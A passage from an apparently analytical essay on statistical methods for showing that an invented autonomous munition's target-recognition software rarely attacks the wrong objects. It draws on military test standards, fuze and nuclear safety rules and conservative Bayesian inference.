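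Littlewood and Strigini quote civil aviation certification guidance that sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. The guidance relies on good engineering practice instead. They object that regulators still want a very low failure probability and have merely accepted an inadequate way of showing it. In 2011, they added that even people who reject numerical requirements disagree about which practices are best, and that the only way to settle the disagreement is to ask how often the resulting systems fail.

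Ladkin seems right about claims that no feasible evidence could support, but a weapon's buyer still needs some figure for the failure rate. A campaign of 100,000 engagement decisions will produce some number of wrongful attacks whether or not anyone estimates it. A weak limit that the evidence supports, such as the 1% from the hypothetical munition's live trials, is more useful to a commander than an unsupported figure of one in a million or no figure at all.

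The remaining option is to require less reliability from the software. At the time of the 1993 paper, British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If a buyer assumed that rate per decision for the hypothetical munition, the campaign would produce ten wrongful engagements on average. To reduce that to the 0.1 implied by the manufacturer's claim, a separate safeguard would have to stop 99 of every 100 wrongful attacks, including those in the scenes where the software is most likely to fail.

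## How military programmes demonstrate reliability today

Weapons engineers have long divided strict requirements between the software and a separate safeguard. Fuze designers were already doing this in the 1960s, because they could not fire millions of fuzes to measure how often one goes off early. For looser requirements, such as how often a missile works when launched, the armed forces run tests and count the failures.

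### Planning a demonstration test

The buyer and the developer first agree on two levels of reliability. The minimum acceptable value is the level at which the buyer would want the system rejected. The design value is the higher level the developer is aiming for. They also agree on the risk of accepting a system that is only at the minimum, and the risk of rejecting one that reaches the design value. These four numbers determine how long the test must be and how many failures are permitted. The testers then run the trials, score them by rules written beforehand, and accept the system if it has no more failures than permitted.

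The usual American reference is MIL-HDBK-781A, the Department of Defense's 1996 handbook *Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments for Engineering, Development Qualification, and Production*. It provides test plans and describes test environments for guidance only. A contractor does not have to comply with it even if a contract cites it as a requirement.

Equipment that crews can repair, such as a radio or a vehicle, usually has a required mean time between failures. Suppose the ground station for the invented munition must average at least 100 hours between failures, its maker has designed it for 300, and both risks are 10%. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the parties can agree on a 927-hour test that allows up to five failures. A station that averages 100 hours would pass 10% of the time, and one that averages 300 would pass 91%.

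A munition can be fired only once, so testers count firings instead of hours. Suppose the buyer wants at least 90% of the munitions to work, the manufacturer has designed for 97%, and each side's risk is again capped at 10%. The planner finds the fewest firings that keep the buyer's risk within that limit if no failures are allowed, then if one is allowed, and so on, until the manufacturer's risk is also within the limit.

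| Failures permitted | Firings | Chance of passing if 90% work | Chance of passing if 97% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 1 | 38 | 9.5% | 68% |
| 2 | 52 | 9.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 65 | 10.0% | 87% |
| 4 | 78 | 9.9% | 91% |

The plan therefore requires 78 firings and allows up to four failures. At a hypothetical price of $50,000 each, the munitions would cost $3.9 million. The same firings would provide little evidence about the rate of wrongful engagements. If none occurred, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate would still be nearly 4%, and lowering it to one in a million would take about $150 billion worth of munitions.

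In a sequential test, which has no fixed length, the testers compare the number of failures with a limit that changes as the test goes on, and they stop as soon as the result is clear. This often saves time with very good or very bad systems. It cannot reduce the three million trials required, though, because a munition with a failure rate exactly at the limit of one in a million has more than a 5% chance of completing any shorter run without a failure.

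### Growth curves

Before a demonstration test, developers usually repair early versions and track the improvement with a growth curve. The engineer James Duane studied such records for hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. When he plotted cumulative failure rate against total test time on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a descending straight line. The steepness of the line is the growth exponent.

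The Crow-AMSAA model, developed by an Army analysis agency, gives Duane's pattern a statistical form. The expected number of failures by test time *T* is *λT*^*β*, where *λ* sets the scale and *β* is below 1 if the system is improving. Dividing *T* by that number gives the average time between failures so far. Dividing that average by *β* gives the current time between failures, which is longer in an improving system because the average still includes the more frequent early failures. Both values grow in proportion to *T*^(1−*β*), so the growth exponent is 1 − *β*.

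A prototype that fails five times in its first 100 hours has averaged 20 hours between failures. If the growth exponent is 0.3, its current mean time between failures is 20/0.7, or about 29 hours. Reaching 290 hours would take about 215,000 hours of testing, because a tenfold improvement multiplies the test time by 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150.

| Growth exponent | Test time for a tenfold improvement | Test time for a hundredfold improvement |
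|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,150 times | 4.6 million times |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The hypothetical munition would need a hundredfold improvement to go from one wrongful engagement in 10,000 decisions to one in a million. If it had reached one in 10,000 after 30,000 test decisions, reaching one in a million would take 300 million test decisions, even with a growth exponent of 0.5. That is a hundred times as many as the failure-free demonstration would require.

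Growth curves are more useful for planning a programme with a modest target, because they show early whether the repairs are on course to meet it. The Department of Defense's handbook on the subject, *Reliability Growth Management* (MIL-HDBK-189C, 2011), is again only guidance. According to EverySpec's catalogue entry *MIL-HDBK-189*, the 2009 edition was not intended to cover growth testing of software, although it counted software failures as they occurred. *Reliability Growth Guidance*, a document on the website of the Pentagon's operational test office, recommends growth models for hardware and for systems that mix hardware, software and people, but puts systems whose reliability depends mainly on their software in a separate class.

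A loitering munition can fail because of its hardware or its software, but its wrongful engagements depend largely on software. A single reliability growth curve for all failures could therefore mislead the buyer. If engineers replaced weak batteries and loose connectors, the curve would rise steadily even if the munition mistook harvesters for missile launchers as often as before. An assessor should ask for a separate curve for wrongful engagements, even if it has too few points to be of much use.

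### Requirements that programmes missed

Many American programmes have failed to demonstrate even levels of reliability that tests can measure. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), 30% of 170 systems that the Pentagon's operational test office had overseen since 1985 had not demonstrated their required reliability. In a separate review for 2011, the office found that 9 of 15 systems (60%) had missed their requirements, compared with 46%, 34% and 25% in the three preceding years.

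These numbers do not show a clear trend. With only 15 systems in a year, a result of 60% is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 32% and 84%. A system may also meet its requirement but fail to demonstrate it because the test was too short. Still, the record is poor, given that the programmes themselves had accepted these requirements.

Cherry, Easterling and colleagues (2015) write in *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* that half of the 52 major systems the office reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, yet all 52 went into full-rate production. They attribute this to the perceived urgency of getting new technology to the troops. A hurried buyer might also overlook a missed limit on wrongful engagements, so the programme should also decide in advance what happens if the munition doesn't meet that limit.

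The review also describes a criticism of MIL-STD-785B, an older standard that the department cancelled in 1998. The standard assumed that about 30% of a system's reliability would come from design choices and 70% from growth during testing. For very low failure rates, the larger share has to come from design, because tests find too few of the rare faults.

### Fuzes and the one-in-a-million rule

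A fuze has to keep the warhead from exploding until the weapon is safely away from the people who launched it, then set it off at the target. The US Navy report *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) gives typical requirements for the part that does this. It must have a reliability of up to 0.995 at 90% confidence, which testers could show with 460 failure-free firings. Its safety may fail at most once in a million opportunities, which would take 2.3 million failure-free trials to show at the same confidence. Fowler says such a low rate is difficult to determine with adequate confidence across everything that can happen to a weapon between the factory and the target, including accidents and combat. Fuze engineers therefore choose the safest practical design over a more convenient one they cannot prove safe.

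*MIL-STD-1316E* relaxes its one-in-a-million limit once the arming sequence has begun and the weapon moves away from its crew. For weapons fired from a tube, the standard allows one in 10,000 to arm before leaving the tube, but only one in a million to go off inside it. It allows one in 1,000 to arm between leaving the tube and reaching a safe distance.

The one-in-a-million limit goes back at least to a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, an American weapons laboratory. *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited* (Gladstone, 2003) quotes the minutes. The participants wanted "a reasonably good chance that no deaths would occur" when the army fired its whole stockpile of an item. They reasoned that a fuze with two independent safety features could meet a limit of one failure in five million even if each feature failed once in 2,500 times, because both would fail together only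 once in 6.25 million times (2,500 × 2,500).

Testing the two features separately makes the number of trials manageable. Showing at 95% confidence that a feature fails no more than once in 2,500 trials takes about 7,500 trials without a failure, so testing both takes about 15,000. Testing the whole fuze would take nearly 19 million. The confidence remains at least 95% because, if the product of the two failure rates were above one in 6.25 million, at least one feature would have to fail more often than once in 2,500 trials, and that feature would pass its own test at most 5% of the time.

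The multiplication is valid only if the features fail independently, so the standard is meant to make them independent by design. Different physical conditions must release them, such as the shock of launch and the rush of air in flight, and at least one must occur after the weapon begins to move. A crate that falls off a lorry may produce the shock but not the airflow. The standard also forbids designs in which a single fault could arm the fuze before or at the start of the arming sequence.

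Engineers combine the component failure rates in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of faults lead to an accident. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a presentation by an engineer in the US Army's fuze division, explains the arithmetic. If an accident requires both fault A and fault B, engineers multiply their probabilities. If either fault is enough, the probability of an accident is A + B − AB.

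The Army's review board tells engineers to assume that software has a failure probability of about 100%. Suppose the software in a hypothetical munition's fuze always orders arming at the wrong time, but two locks, each with a failure rate of one in 2,500, stand between that order and the warhead. The probability of arming is still only 1 × 1/2,500 × 1/2,500, or one in 6.25 million. This figure doesn't depend on the software's reliability, so engineers don't have to estimate it. If a worker on the assembly line leaves out both locks in one fuze in two million, the total probability rises to about one in 1.5 million, and most of that risk comes from the assembly error.

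The result is only as good as the numbers that go into the tree. Redington says these come from conservative engineering judgement, fault-tree software, historical documents and a handbook of failure rates for electronic parts. The National Research Council described the handbook as increasingly outdated. Redington also warns that listing the ways a system can fail takes imagination and that the list is never complete. Fowler concedes that judging whether a device meets the limit is partly subjective, which is why the standard adds specific design rules. The "one in a million" figure for a fuze is therefore less of a measured failure rate than the 4% from 78 firings, but it has a much better physical explanation.

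None of this protects a bus from the hypothetical munition. The locks are meant to keep the warhead safe until the munition is clear of its crew, and they may already have opened, as designed, by the time it is searching for targets. Fowler notes that the standard's safety requirements normally do not apply to target detection.

### Flight termination at 0.999

If a missile or drone on a test range turns towards a town, a flight termination system lets safety staff, or an automatic unit on board, destroy it or bring it down before it gets there. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American military ranges share, requires these systems to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. To demonstrate that from test results alone, testers would have to terminate 2,995 flights without a failure.

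The standard requires a reliability analysis, but under its recommended route the figure counts as met if the developer follows the standard's rules for design, component tests and checks before flight. The system needs two separate chains of components, each with its own batteries and cables, so that no single fault can disable it. It must also work when the vehicle's other systems have failed. Manufacturers put each unit of a single-flight component through eight cycles of heat and cold, and the samples used to qualify the design through 24 cycles at more extreme temperatures. An independent party must check the software.

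The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure for civil rocket launches and called for a statistically valid model built from the reliability of every subsystem. In both cases, "95% confidence" describes a prediction. The military standard's presumption is based on what engineers have learned about such components from many earlier flights, both normal and errant. It would be hard to write comparable rules for recognition software, because nobody has a list of design features and tests that have reliably kept such software from attacking the wrong objects, such as tractors.

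### Nuclear weapons

The limits for American nuclear weapons are lower still. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash. If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

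Weapons engineers support these figures without nuclear tests and with only limited tests of other kinds, using three principles. Isolation means that a barrier keeps electrical energy away from the detonators. Incompatibility means that the barrier opens only for a signal that lightning or a damaged cable is very unlikely to produce. Inoperability means that in a severe fire or crash, a part needed for detonation fails before the barrier does.

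The argument works because the dangerous conditions, such as a short circuit, look nothing like the intended one, a coded signal. An autonomous munition, however, has to tell a tank from a similar-looking object, such as a tractor under a tarpaulin, using the same kind of sensor readings that may be misleading it.

### Measuring a margin instead of counting failures

Engineers can sometimes measure how close a system came to failing. Gladstone cites a NATO agreement under which, in extreme conditions, the pressure in a cannon's chamber should exceed the design pressure in at most one round in a million. Engineers can check this without bursting a cannon, because a gauge records the pressure of every round. They could fire 100 rounds, fit a bell curve to the readings and set the design pressure about 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If the average were 300 megapascals and the standard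 deviation 5 (both invented), the design pressure would be about 324 megapascals.

Firing 100 rounds reveals very little about the far end of the curve. For a cannon, physics gives some reason to expect the pressure to vary smoothly with the propellant and the temperature. Recognition software scores how closely an object matches the target profile, and a manufacturer could fit a curve to the scores of thousands of harmless vehicles. But if every harvester in that sample scored close to zero, the curve would give no warning that another harvester, in low sun, might score higher than most tanks.

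### A level of rigour for software

The Pentagon's general standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, rates most hazards by the severity and probability of an accident, but makes an exception for software. According to the standard, as quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, it is "difficult at best" to work out how likely one software function is to fail, and past failure records cannot supply the figure. Developers usually write a program for one application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they would for a standard valve or relay.

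The standard replaces the probability with a measure of how much control the software has over the hardware, using five categories that range from autonomous control to no effect on safety. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index, which sets the level of rigour, meaning the analysis and testing required of the developer. The invented munition's recognition software would fall into the most demanding level, because it acts autonomously and a mistake could kill. Its developer would have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If it left any of this work undone, the safety engineers would have to record the omission as a risk.

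A level of rigour is a sensible way to decide where to spend effort, but it doesn't give a failure rate. It also suits learned software less well than ordinary programs, in which a reviewer can look for the line that handles a boundary wrongly. A learned recogniser's behaviour comes mostly from millions of numbers set during training, so the munition can confuse a harvester with a launcher even if the code that multiplies those numbers is flawless. Reviewers can usefully check whether the training images include farm machinery at dusk, but nobody knows how much a given amount of such work lowers the rate of wrongful engagements.

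### Which methods suit target recognition

Demonstration tests work much the same way for learned recognition as for fuzes if the required limit on the failure rate is modest. About 3,000 realistic trials without a failure would support a limit of one in 1,000 for either. Reaching one in a million requires something like the separate locks that fuze designers use, and these must prevent a wrongful attack without relying on the same recognition system.

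A geographic boundary is the easiest safeguard to build. The hypothetical munition could carry a small separate unit, with its own battery and navigation, that disables the warhead outside the permitted area. If the munition strayed on one flight in 1,000 and the unit failed on one in 1,000 of those occasions, an armed munition would leave the area once in a million flights. The designers would have to keep the two from sharing a weakness such as reliance on GPS, because one jammer could then mislead both.

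Inside the boundary, a wrongful attack happens only if an object is not a target and the software strikes it anyway. If the fuze engineers' rule applied and the software got no credit for recognising harmless objects, such objects could make up at most one in a million of those it assessed. The weapon could then effectively be used only where there are no civilians, which is close to how navies use their automatic guns at sea.

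If tests had shown that the software strikes at most one harmless object in 1,000, harmless objects could make up as many as one in 1,000 of those it meets. An army might support each figure with about 3,000 observations, by watching the area until it had seen 3,000 objects, none of them harmless, and by showing the munition 3,000 harmless objects, none of which it attacked. The harmless objects in the test would have to resemble those likely to stray into the area. The observations of the area would also have to stay valid until the munition arrived, and a column of refugees could invalidate them within an hour.

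Over farmland, the method barely helps. If 90% of the objects there were harmless, the software itself would have to strike no more than one in 900,000 harmless objects, and showing that would take about 2.7 million failure-free trials.

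## Adding prior evidence by conservative Bayesian inference

A buyer who cannot run millions of trials still knows something about a munition before its first test, such as how its developers worked and what safeguards they built in. Bayes' rule can combine that knowledge with the trial results, but it needs a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every range of *p*. Nobody's knowledge is that detailed, so statisticians often fill the gaps with a convenient standard distribution. That choice can determine the result without anyone noticing, as it could for the new dye.

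Suppose two assessors of the hypothetical munition are both 90% sure that its failure probability is at most one in a million. The first spreads the other 10% evenly over all higher values, up to certain failure. After 300 failure-free live trials, the first assessor is 99.96% sure that the munition meets the claim. The second puts the other 10% just above one in a million and ends up 90.003% sure. The difference comes from how they distributed the 10%, which neither had tried to justify. The first assessor's even spread assumes that a munition over the limit is almost certainly far over it, and such a munition would very probably fail at least once in 300 trials.

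Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that such extra assumptions can make the reasoning dangerously unsound. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) likewise questions the use of any particular family of curves for safety-critical systems, because these systems produce so little failure data.

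### The worst prior that fits one belief

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states only a prior confidence, *θ*, that *p* is at most some small value *e*, which must be below the claimed limit, *b*. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least favourable result after the trials.

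After *n* trials without a failure, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of *p* by (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that a munition with that value would pass all *n*. The posterior confidence in the claim is the total of these products for values up to *b*, divided by their total for all values. The worst prior therefore makes the total for values up to *b* as small as possible and the total for values above *b* as large as possible.

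The probability *θ* has to go somewhere between 0 and *e*. Of the munitions in that range, one with *p* equal to *e* is the least likely to pass, so all of *θ* goes there. The remaining 1 − *θ* can go anywhere above *e*. Any of it placed between *e* and *b* would support the claim, so none goes there. Among munitions over the limit, the likeliest to pass is one only just over it, so the whole remainder goes just above *b*. The guaranteed posterior confidence is therefore

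*θ*(1 − *e*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *e*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)^*n*].

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version that also covers records with failures. Unlike the 95% in the rule of three, the result is a probability that the claim is true, given the stated belief.

### What the munition's claim would need

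For the invented claim, *b* is one in a million. The most favourable choice of *e* is zero, which makes *θ* the probability that the munition never attacks wrongly. The table shows how many failure-free trials would then guarantee 95% posterior confidence, and how much confidence the 300 live trials provide.

| Prior confidence *θ* | Failure-free trials needed for 95% | Guaranteed confidence after 300 trials |
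|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million | 10.003% |
| 50% | 2.9 million | 50.008% |
| 90% | 750,000 | 90.003% |
| 94% | 190,000 | 94.002% |
| 95% | None | 95.001% |

An assessor who gives the claim even odds before testing needs about as many trials as the rule of three requires. One who is already 90% sure needs a quarter as many, but that is still 2,500 times the 300 live trials.

A less extreme belief requires more trials. If the assessor is 90% sure only that *p* is at most one in 10 million, the number rises from 750,000 to 830,000. If *e* is half the claimed limit, the number is 1.5 million, twice the original 750,000, because the trials then have to distinguish between two munitions whose failure rates differ only by a factor of two.

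The formula is easier to read as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. When *e* is zero, *n* failure-free trials multiply the odds by 1/(1 − *b*)^*n*, or about exp(*nb*). No other choice of *e* gives a larger guaranteed multiplier. For 300 live trials and a limit of one in a million, the multiplier is 1.0003, so the trials contribute almost nothing. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, the assessor must start with odds of 18.994 to 1, a prior confidence of 94.9986%.

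The same 300 trials are much more useful for weaker claims.

| Claimed limit on *p* | Multiplier from 300 trials | Prior confidence needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20.4 | 48% |
| 1 in 400 | 2.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.35 | 93.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0003 | 94.9986% |

With 90% prior confidence that the munition is extremely reliable, the buyer could therefore justify a limit of about one in 400, whereas the trials alone support one in 100. The planned campaign could still produce 250 wrongful attacks at that limit. With 10% prior confidence, the supportable limit would be 1.7%, which is worse than the limit given by the rule of three.

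### The average failure probability

A planner may want to multiply the number of engagement decisions by a single figure, the expected failure probability, which is the average of *p* weighted by the assessor's beliefs. Bishop and colleagues worked out the worst case for this average. The worst prior again has two points, one of them at *e*, but the second now lies at an intermediate failure probability rather than just above *b*. This is because a higher failure probability adds more to the average but makes it less likely that the munition would have passed every test.

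For the invented munition, with *θ* at 90%, *e* at zero and 300 failure-free trials, the second point is a failure rate of about one in 290. A munition with that failure rate would pass all 300 trials 35% of the time. The worst-case average is about 1.3 failures in 10,000, or about 13 wrongful attacks in the campaign.

An assessor who reused the worst prior from the confidence calculation would get 0.01 wrongful attacks, 1,300 times fewer, because that prior puts the doubtful munition's failure probability just above one in a million. Zhao and colleagues warn against this mistake, since a prior that is cautious for one question can be far too optimistic for another.

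The method also shows the weakness of an informal argument that Bishop and colleagues describe from the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor. Some of those involved seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as certain. Before any testing, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the stricter figure. Failure-free testing makes the step far more reasonable. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands, the worst-case average probability of failure per demand is about one in 95 before testing and about one in 1,750 after only 50 failure-free demands.

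A requirement on the average takes far fewer trials to meet than one at 95% confidence. With *θ* at 90% and *e* at zero, about 39,000 failure-free trials bring the worst-case average down to one in a million, compared with 750,000 for 95% confidence in the same limit. But a low average still allows a small chance of a much higher failure rate. After those 39,000 trials, there could still be a 4% chance that the munition fails once in 38,000 decisions, which would mean two or three wrongful attacks in the campaign.

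### The chance of a clean campaign

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from the probability that software has no faults and ask how likely it is to get through a long period of use without failing. A fault-free program never fails, so as the period gets longer, the guaranteed probability of failure-free operation levels off at the probability that the program is fault-free instead of falling towards zero.

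If an assessor is 90% sure before testing that the invented munition can never attack wrongly, 300 failure-free trials imply at least a 94.0% chance of no wrong attacks in the next 1,500 decisions. For the whole campaign of 100,000 decisions, the chance is at least 90.2%, barely above the assessor's initial 90%. The prior based on Haldane's work, which gives half its probability to a perfect munition, made a campaign without wrong attacks 99.7% likely, but the worst prior that gives a perfect munition the same probability guarantees only 50.6%.

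Short periods of use need less evidence, so the calculation suits the stepwise expansion that Strigini suggested for driverless cars. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this point about new aircraft types, which initially need only enough evidence to cover a small fleet's first months in service.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the survival problem for any number of stated beliefs, with or without failures in the record. In one example, the system must have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. Showing this with a uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free tests. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of *p*, and found that the worst prior consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861 tests.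 The tenfold difference comes from details of the uniform prior that an assessor would probably never have thought about.

### When a failure occurs

After repairing a fault, the manufacturer can keep the whole test record or restart the count. According to Salako and Muhammad, Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the record and assume the repair changed nothing. For the 46-demand requirement, with a uniform prior, one failure raises the total number of tests required from 4,602 to 9,229. Even if the failure came on the last of the original 4,602 tests, the manufacturer would need 4,627 more, slightly more than the 4,602 required after a restart.

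That ordering depends on the requirement. Suppose the requirement is 95% confidence in a limit of one in a million, again with a uniform prior. If a failure occurred at 2.9 million trials, keeping the record would leave 1.84 million to run, fewer than starting again. A cautious buyer could require the larger number of further trials.

Under conservative Bayesian inference, a failure lowers confidence far more. If the assessor's favourable belief was that the munition is perfect, one wrongful engagement disproves it, and the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by assuming a minimum failure probability. The worst prior then moves the probability *θ* from *e* down to that minimum, where a failure is least likely.

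The number of trials required then depends heavily on the floor. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the hypothetical munition's failure probability is at most one in 10 million, and sets the floor at one in a trillion. After a single failure, the munition needs a total of 14.6 million trials to reach 95% confidence in the claim. With a floor of one in a billion, it needs 7.7 million. No test could show which floor is right, so it is hard to see how a buyer could defend either floor.

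It also matters whether the testers recorded the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. The munition's equivalents are striking a harmless object and ignoring a real target. The distinction makes no difference if there are no failures. After one failure, an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred may ask for a thousandth as many further trials as one who takes its type into account. In cases where the prior evidence allows for one type of failure being practically impossible and that type then occurs, the second assessor could never recover the lost confidence, however long the testing went on.

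### The driverless-car figures

The best-known application is to driverless cars. Zhao and colleagues asked, as RAND had, how many miles without a death would show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. They assumed that every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, and that neither the car nor its surroundings change. They also assumed that the developers aimed for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and that the actual rate could not be below one death per quadrillion (10^15) miles, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect.

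An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the developers met their aim needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars match human drivers, compared with RAND's figure of 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million. The formula gives RAND's figure when prior confidence is about 50%, so the method reduces the required driving only if the assessor starts out more confident than that.

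The reduction in required miles disappears when the claim is close to the developers' own aim, and no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than that aim. The reduction also disappears after a death. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one fatality, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

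For modest targets, the required test mileage becomes practical. If the aim is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the system meets the aim needs about 830 failure-free miles, compared with 2,995 under the classical calculation.

The assumption that nothing changes is the hardest to accept, and recent work tries to relax it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer conditions. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even with this favourable expectation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios in their example replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. For a munition going from a test range to a battlefield, the assessor would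 have to justify a much less plausible assumption, that failure is probably no more likely on the battlefield.

### Whether the method is too pessimistic

Nobody believes that a munition whose failure rate exceeds the limit must exceed it only slightly. Bishop and colleagues call their own treatment of the favourable belief too conservative. It puts all of the probability *θ* at *e*, but a real expert would put some of it below *e* and, after a very long record without failures, would believe in a lower failure rate.

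Their answer is to let the assessor state more beliefs. Suppose the assessor of the hypothetical munition is 90% sure that it is perfect and can also defend assigning half of the remaining 10% to munitions that fail more than once in 1,000 decisions. A few thousand failure-free trials would practically rule those out, and the number needed for 95% confidence in the claim would fall from 750,000 to 54,000. Because one extra belief can remove the need for almost 700,000 trials, there is good reason to demand evidence for it. The faults that matter most in recognition software may be rare ones, such as errors on harvesters in low sun. These faults give a munition a low but still excessive failure rate, which the extra belief makes less likely.

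Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to estimate the probability that a simple, formally verified system has no faults than the probability that its failure rate is tiny. That seems right for a small unit that disables the warhead outside a boundary. It doesn't help with software that recognises tanks, since few people would give such software any real chance of being free of faults.

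Zhao and colleagues also defend the pessimism because a disappointing result shows how far the evidence falls short of the claim. This argument is persuasive for a safety decision. An assessor who finds the worst prior absurd can say which part is absurd and why, and then add that reason to the calculation as a further belief.

### Whether anyone can supply θ

A more serious difficulty is that *θ* is a judgement. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on the probability distribution that describes their beliefs, and are very poor at estimating extreme probabilities. Salako and Muhammad reply that formal methods exist for turning expert judgement into probabilities. NUREG-1150, an American study of nuclear risks, used them for quantities with too little experimental evidence. These methods make the judgement open to inspection and less prone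 to bias, but they do not give a single correct value. Where several values of *θ* are defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation across the range to see whether the conclusion changes.

The hypothetical munition does well on this check for a limit of one in 100, because its 300 live trials give 95% confidence to anyone whose prior confidence is at least 48%. Assessors with prior confidence of 60% and 90% could therefore both approve the claim. For a limit of one in a million, an assessor with 94% prior confidence needs another 190,000 failure-free trials, while one with 95% needs none. Probably no expert could reliably tell those two levels of confidence apart.

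The method's result is conservative for every prior that fits the stated belief, but only if the statistical model is right. According to Salako and Muhammad, Peter Popov compared a version of the method that ignored a car's operating modes with an analysis that included them, and the supposedly conservative version was sometimes more optimistic. The same could happen to an assessor who pooled a munition's trials over farmland with those over open country. The formula also does not allow for trials that resemble each other. Even an assessor with a well-supported *θ* would have to check for both problems before relying on the result.

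## Which prior evidence about weapon autonomy can be defended

The maker of the hypothetical munition wants the buyer to start with 90% prior confidence rather than 50%, because the one-in-a-million claim would then need about a quarter as many failure-free trials. To justify the 90%, the maker could offer a proof that one component is correct, certificates for its development process, the record of its earlier weapons, test scores for the recognition software, and expert opinions.

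Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest asking how likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim it supports were false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Raising confidence from 50% to 90% takes a ratio of nine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of manufacturers whose munitions meet the limit hold a certain quality certificate, and so do 80% of those whose munitions don't. The ratio is then about 1.2, and the certificate raises the buyer's confidence from 50% to 54%. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such ratios, and think rating each probability "low", "medium" or "high" is enough to expose weak evidence.

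### Proof of a simple component

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, which no practical number of trials could do for most programs. This method suits small components such as the unit that disables the munition's warhead outside a boundary. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a component "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never have a critical failure through a design fault, however long it runs. They think an assessor could credibly put the probability that a well-verified component is imperfect at between one in 100 and one in 10,000, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

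The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* lists several ways a proof can mislead. The tools that checked the proof may be unsound, the engineers may have misunderstood what the component has to do, or the formal specification may be wrong or incomplete. An assessor can repeat the proof with a different tool, ask someone who didn't write the specification to compare it with the commander's needs, and test the finished unit. A single failure refutes the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole component.

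It is easier to believe that a program is perfect if the program is simple. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, consider software that must finish its calculations before a deadline. They pair a full-featured program with a stripped-down one that performs only the critical tasks, on a fixed schedule. A simpler model of the stripped-down program gives a more pessimistic estimate of its running time, but one that is easier to trust. The munition's guard could follow the same approach if it only checked its position and the time on a fixed schedule and disabled the warhead 200 metres before the boundary. Burns and Littlewood also assume that the deadline is right. Both programs could meet a deadline that someone had set too late, just as the guard could correctly enforce the wrong boundary.

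### A simple guard on a complex weapon

Littlewood and Rushby's design has a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, and a simple channel B, which may be perfect. In the munition, A is the software that navigates and chooses what to attack, and B is the guard that enforces the limits on area and time. An armed attack outside those limits requires both to fail.

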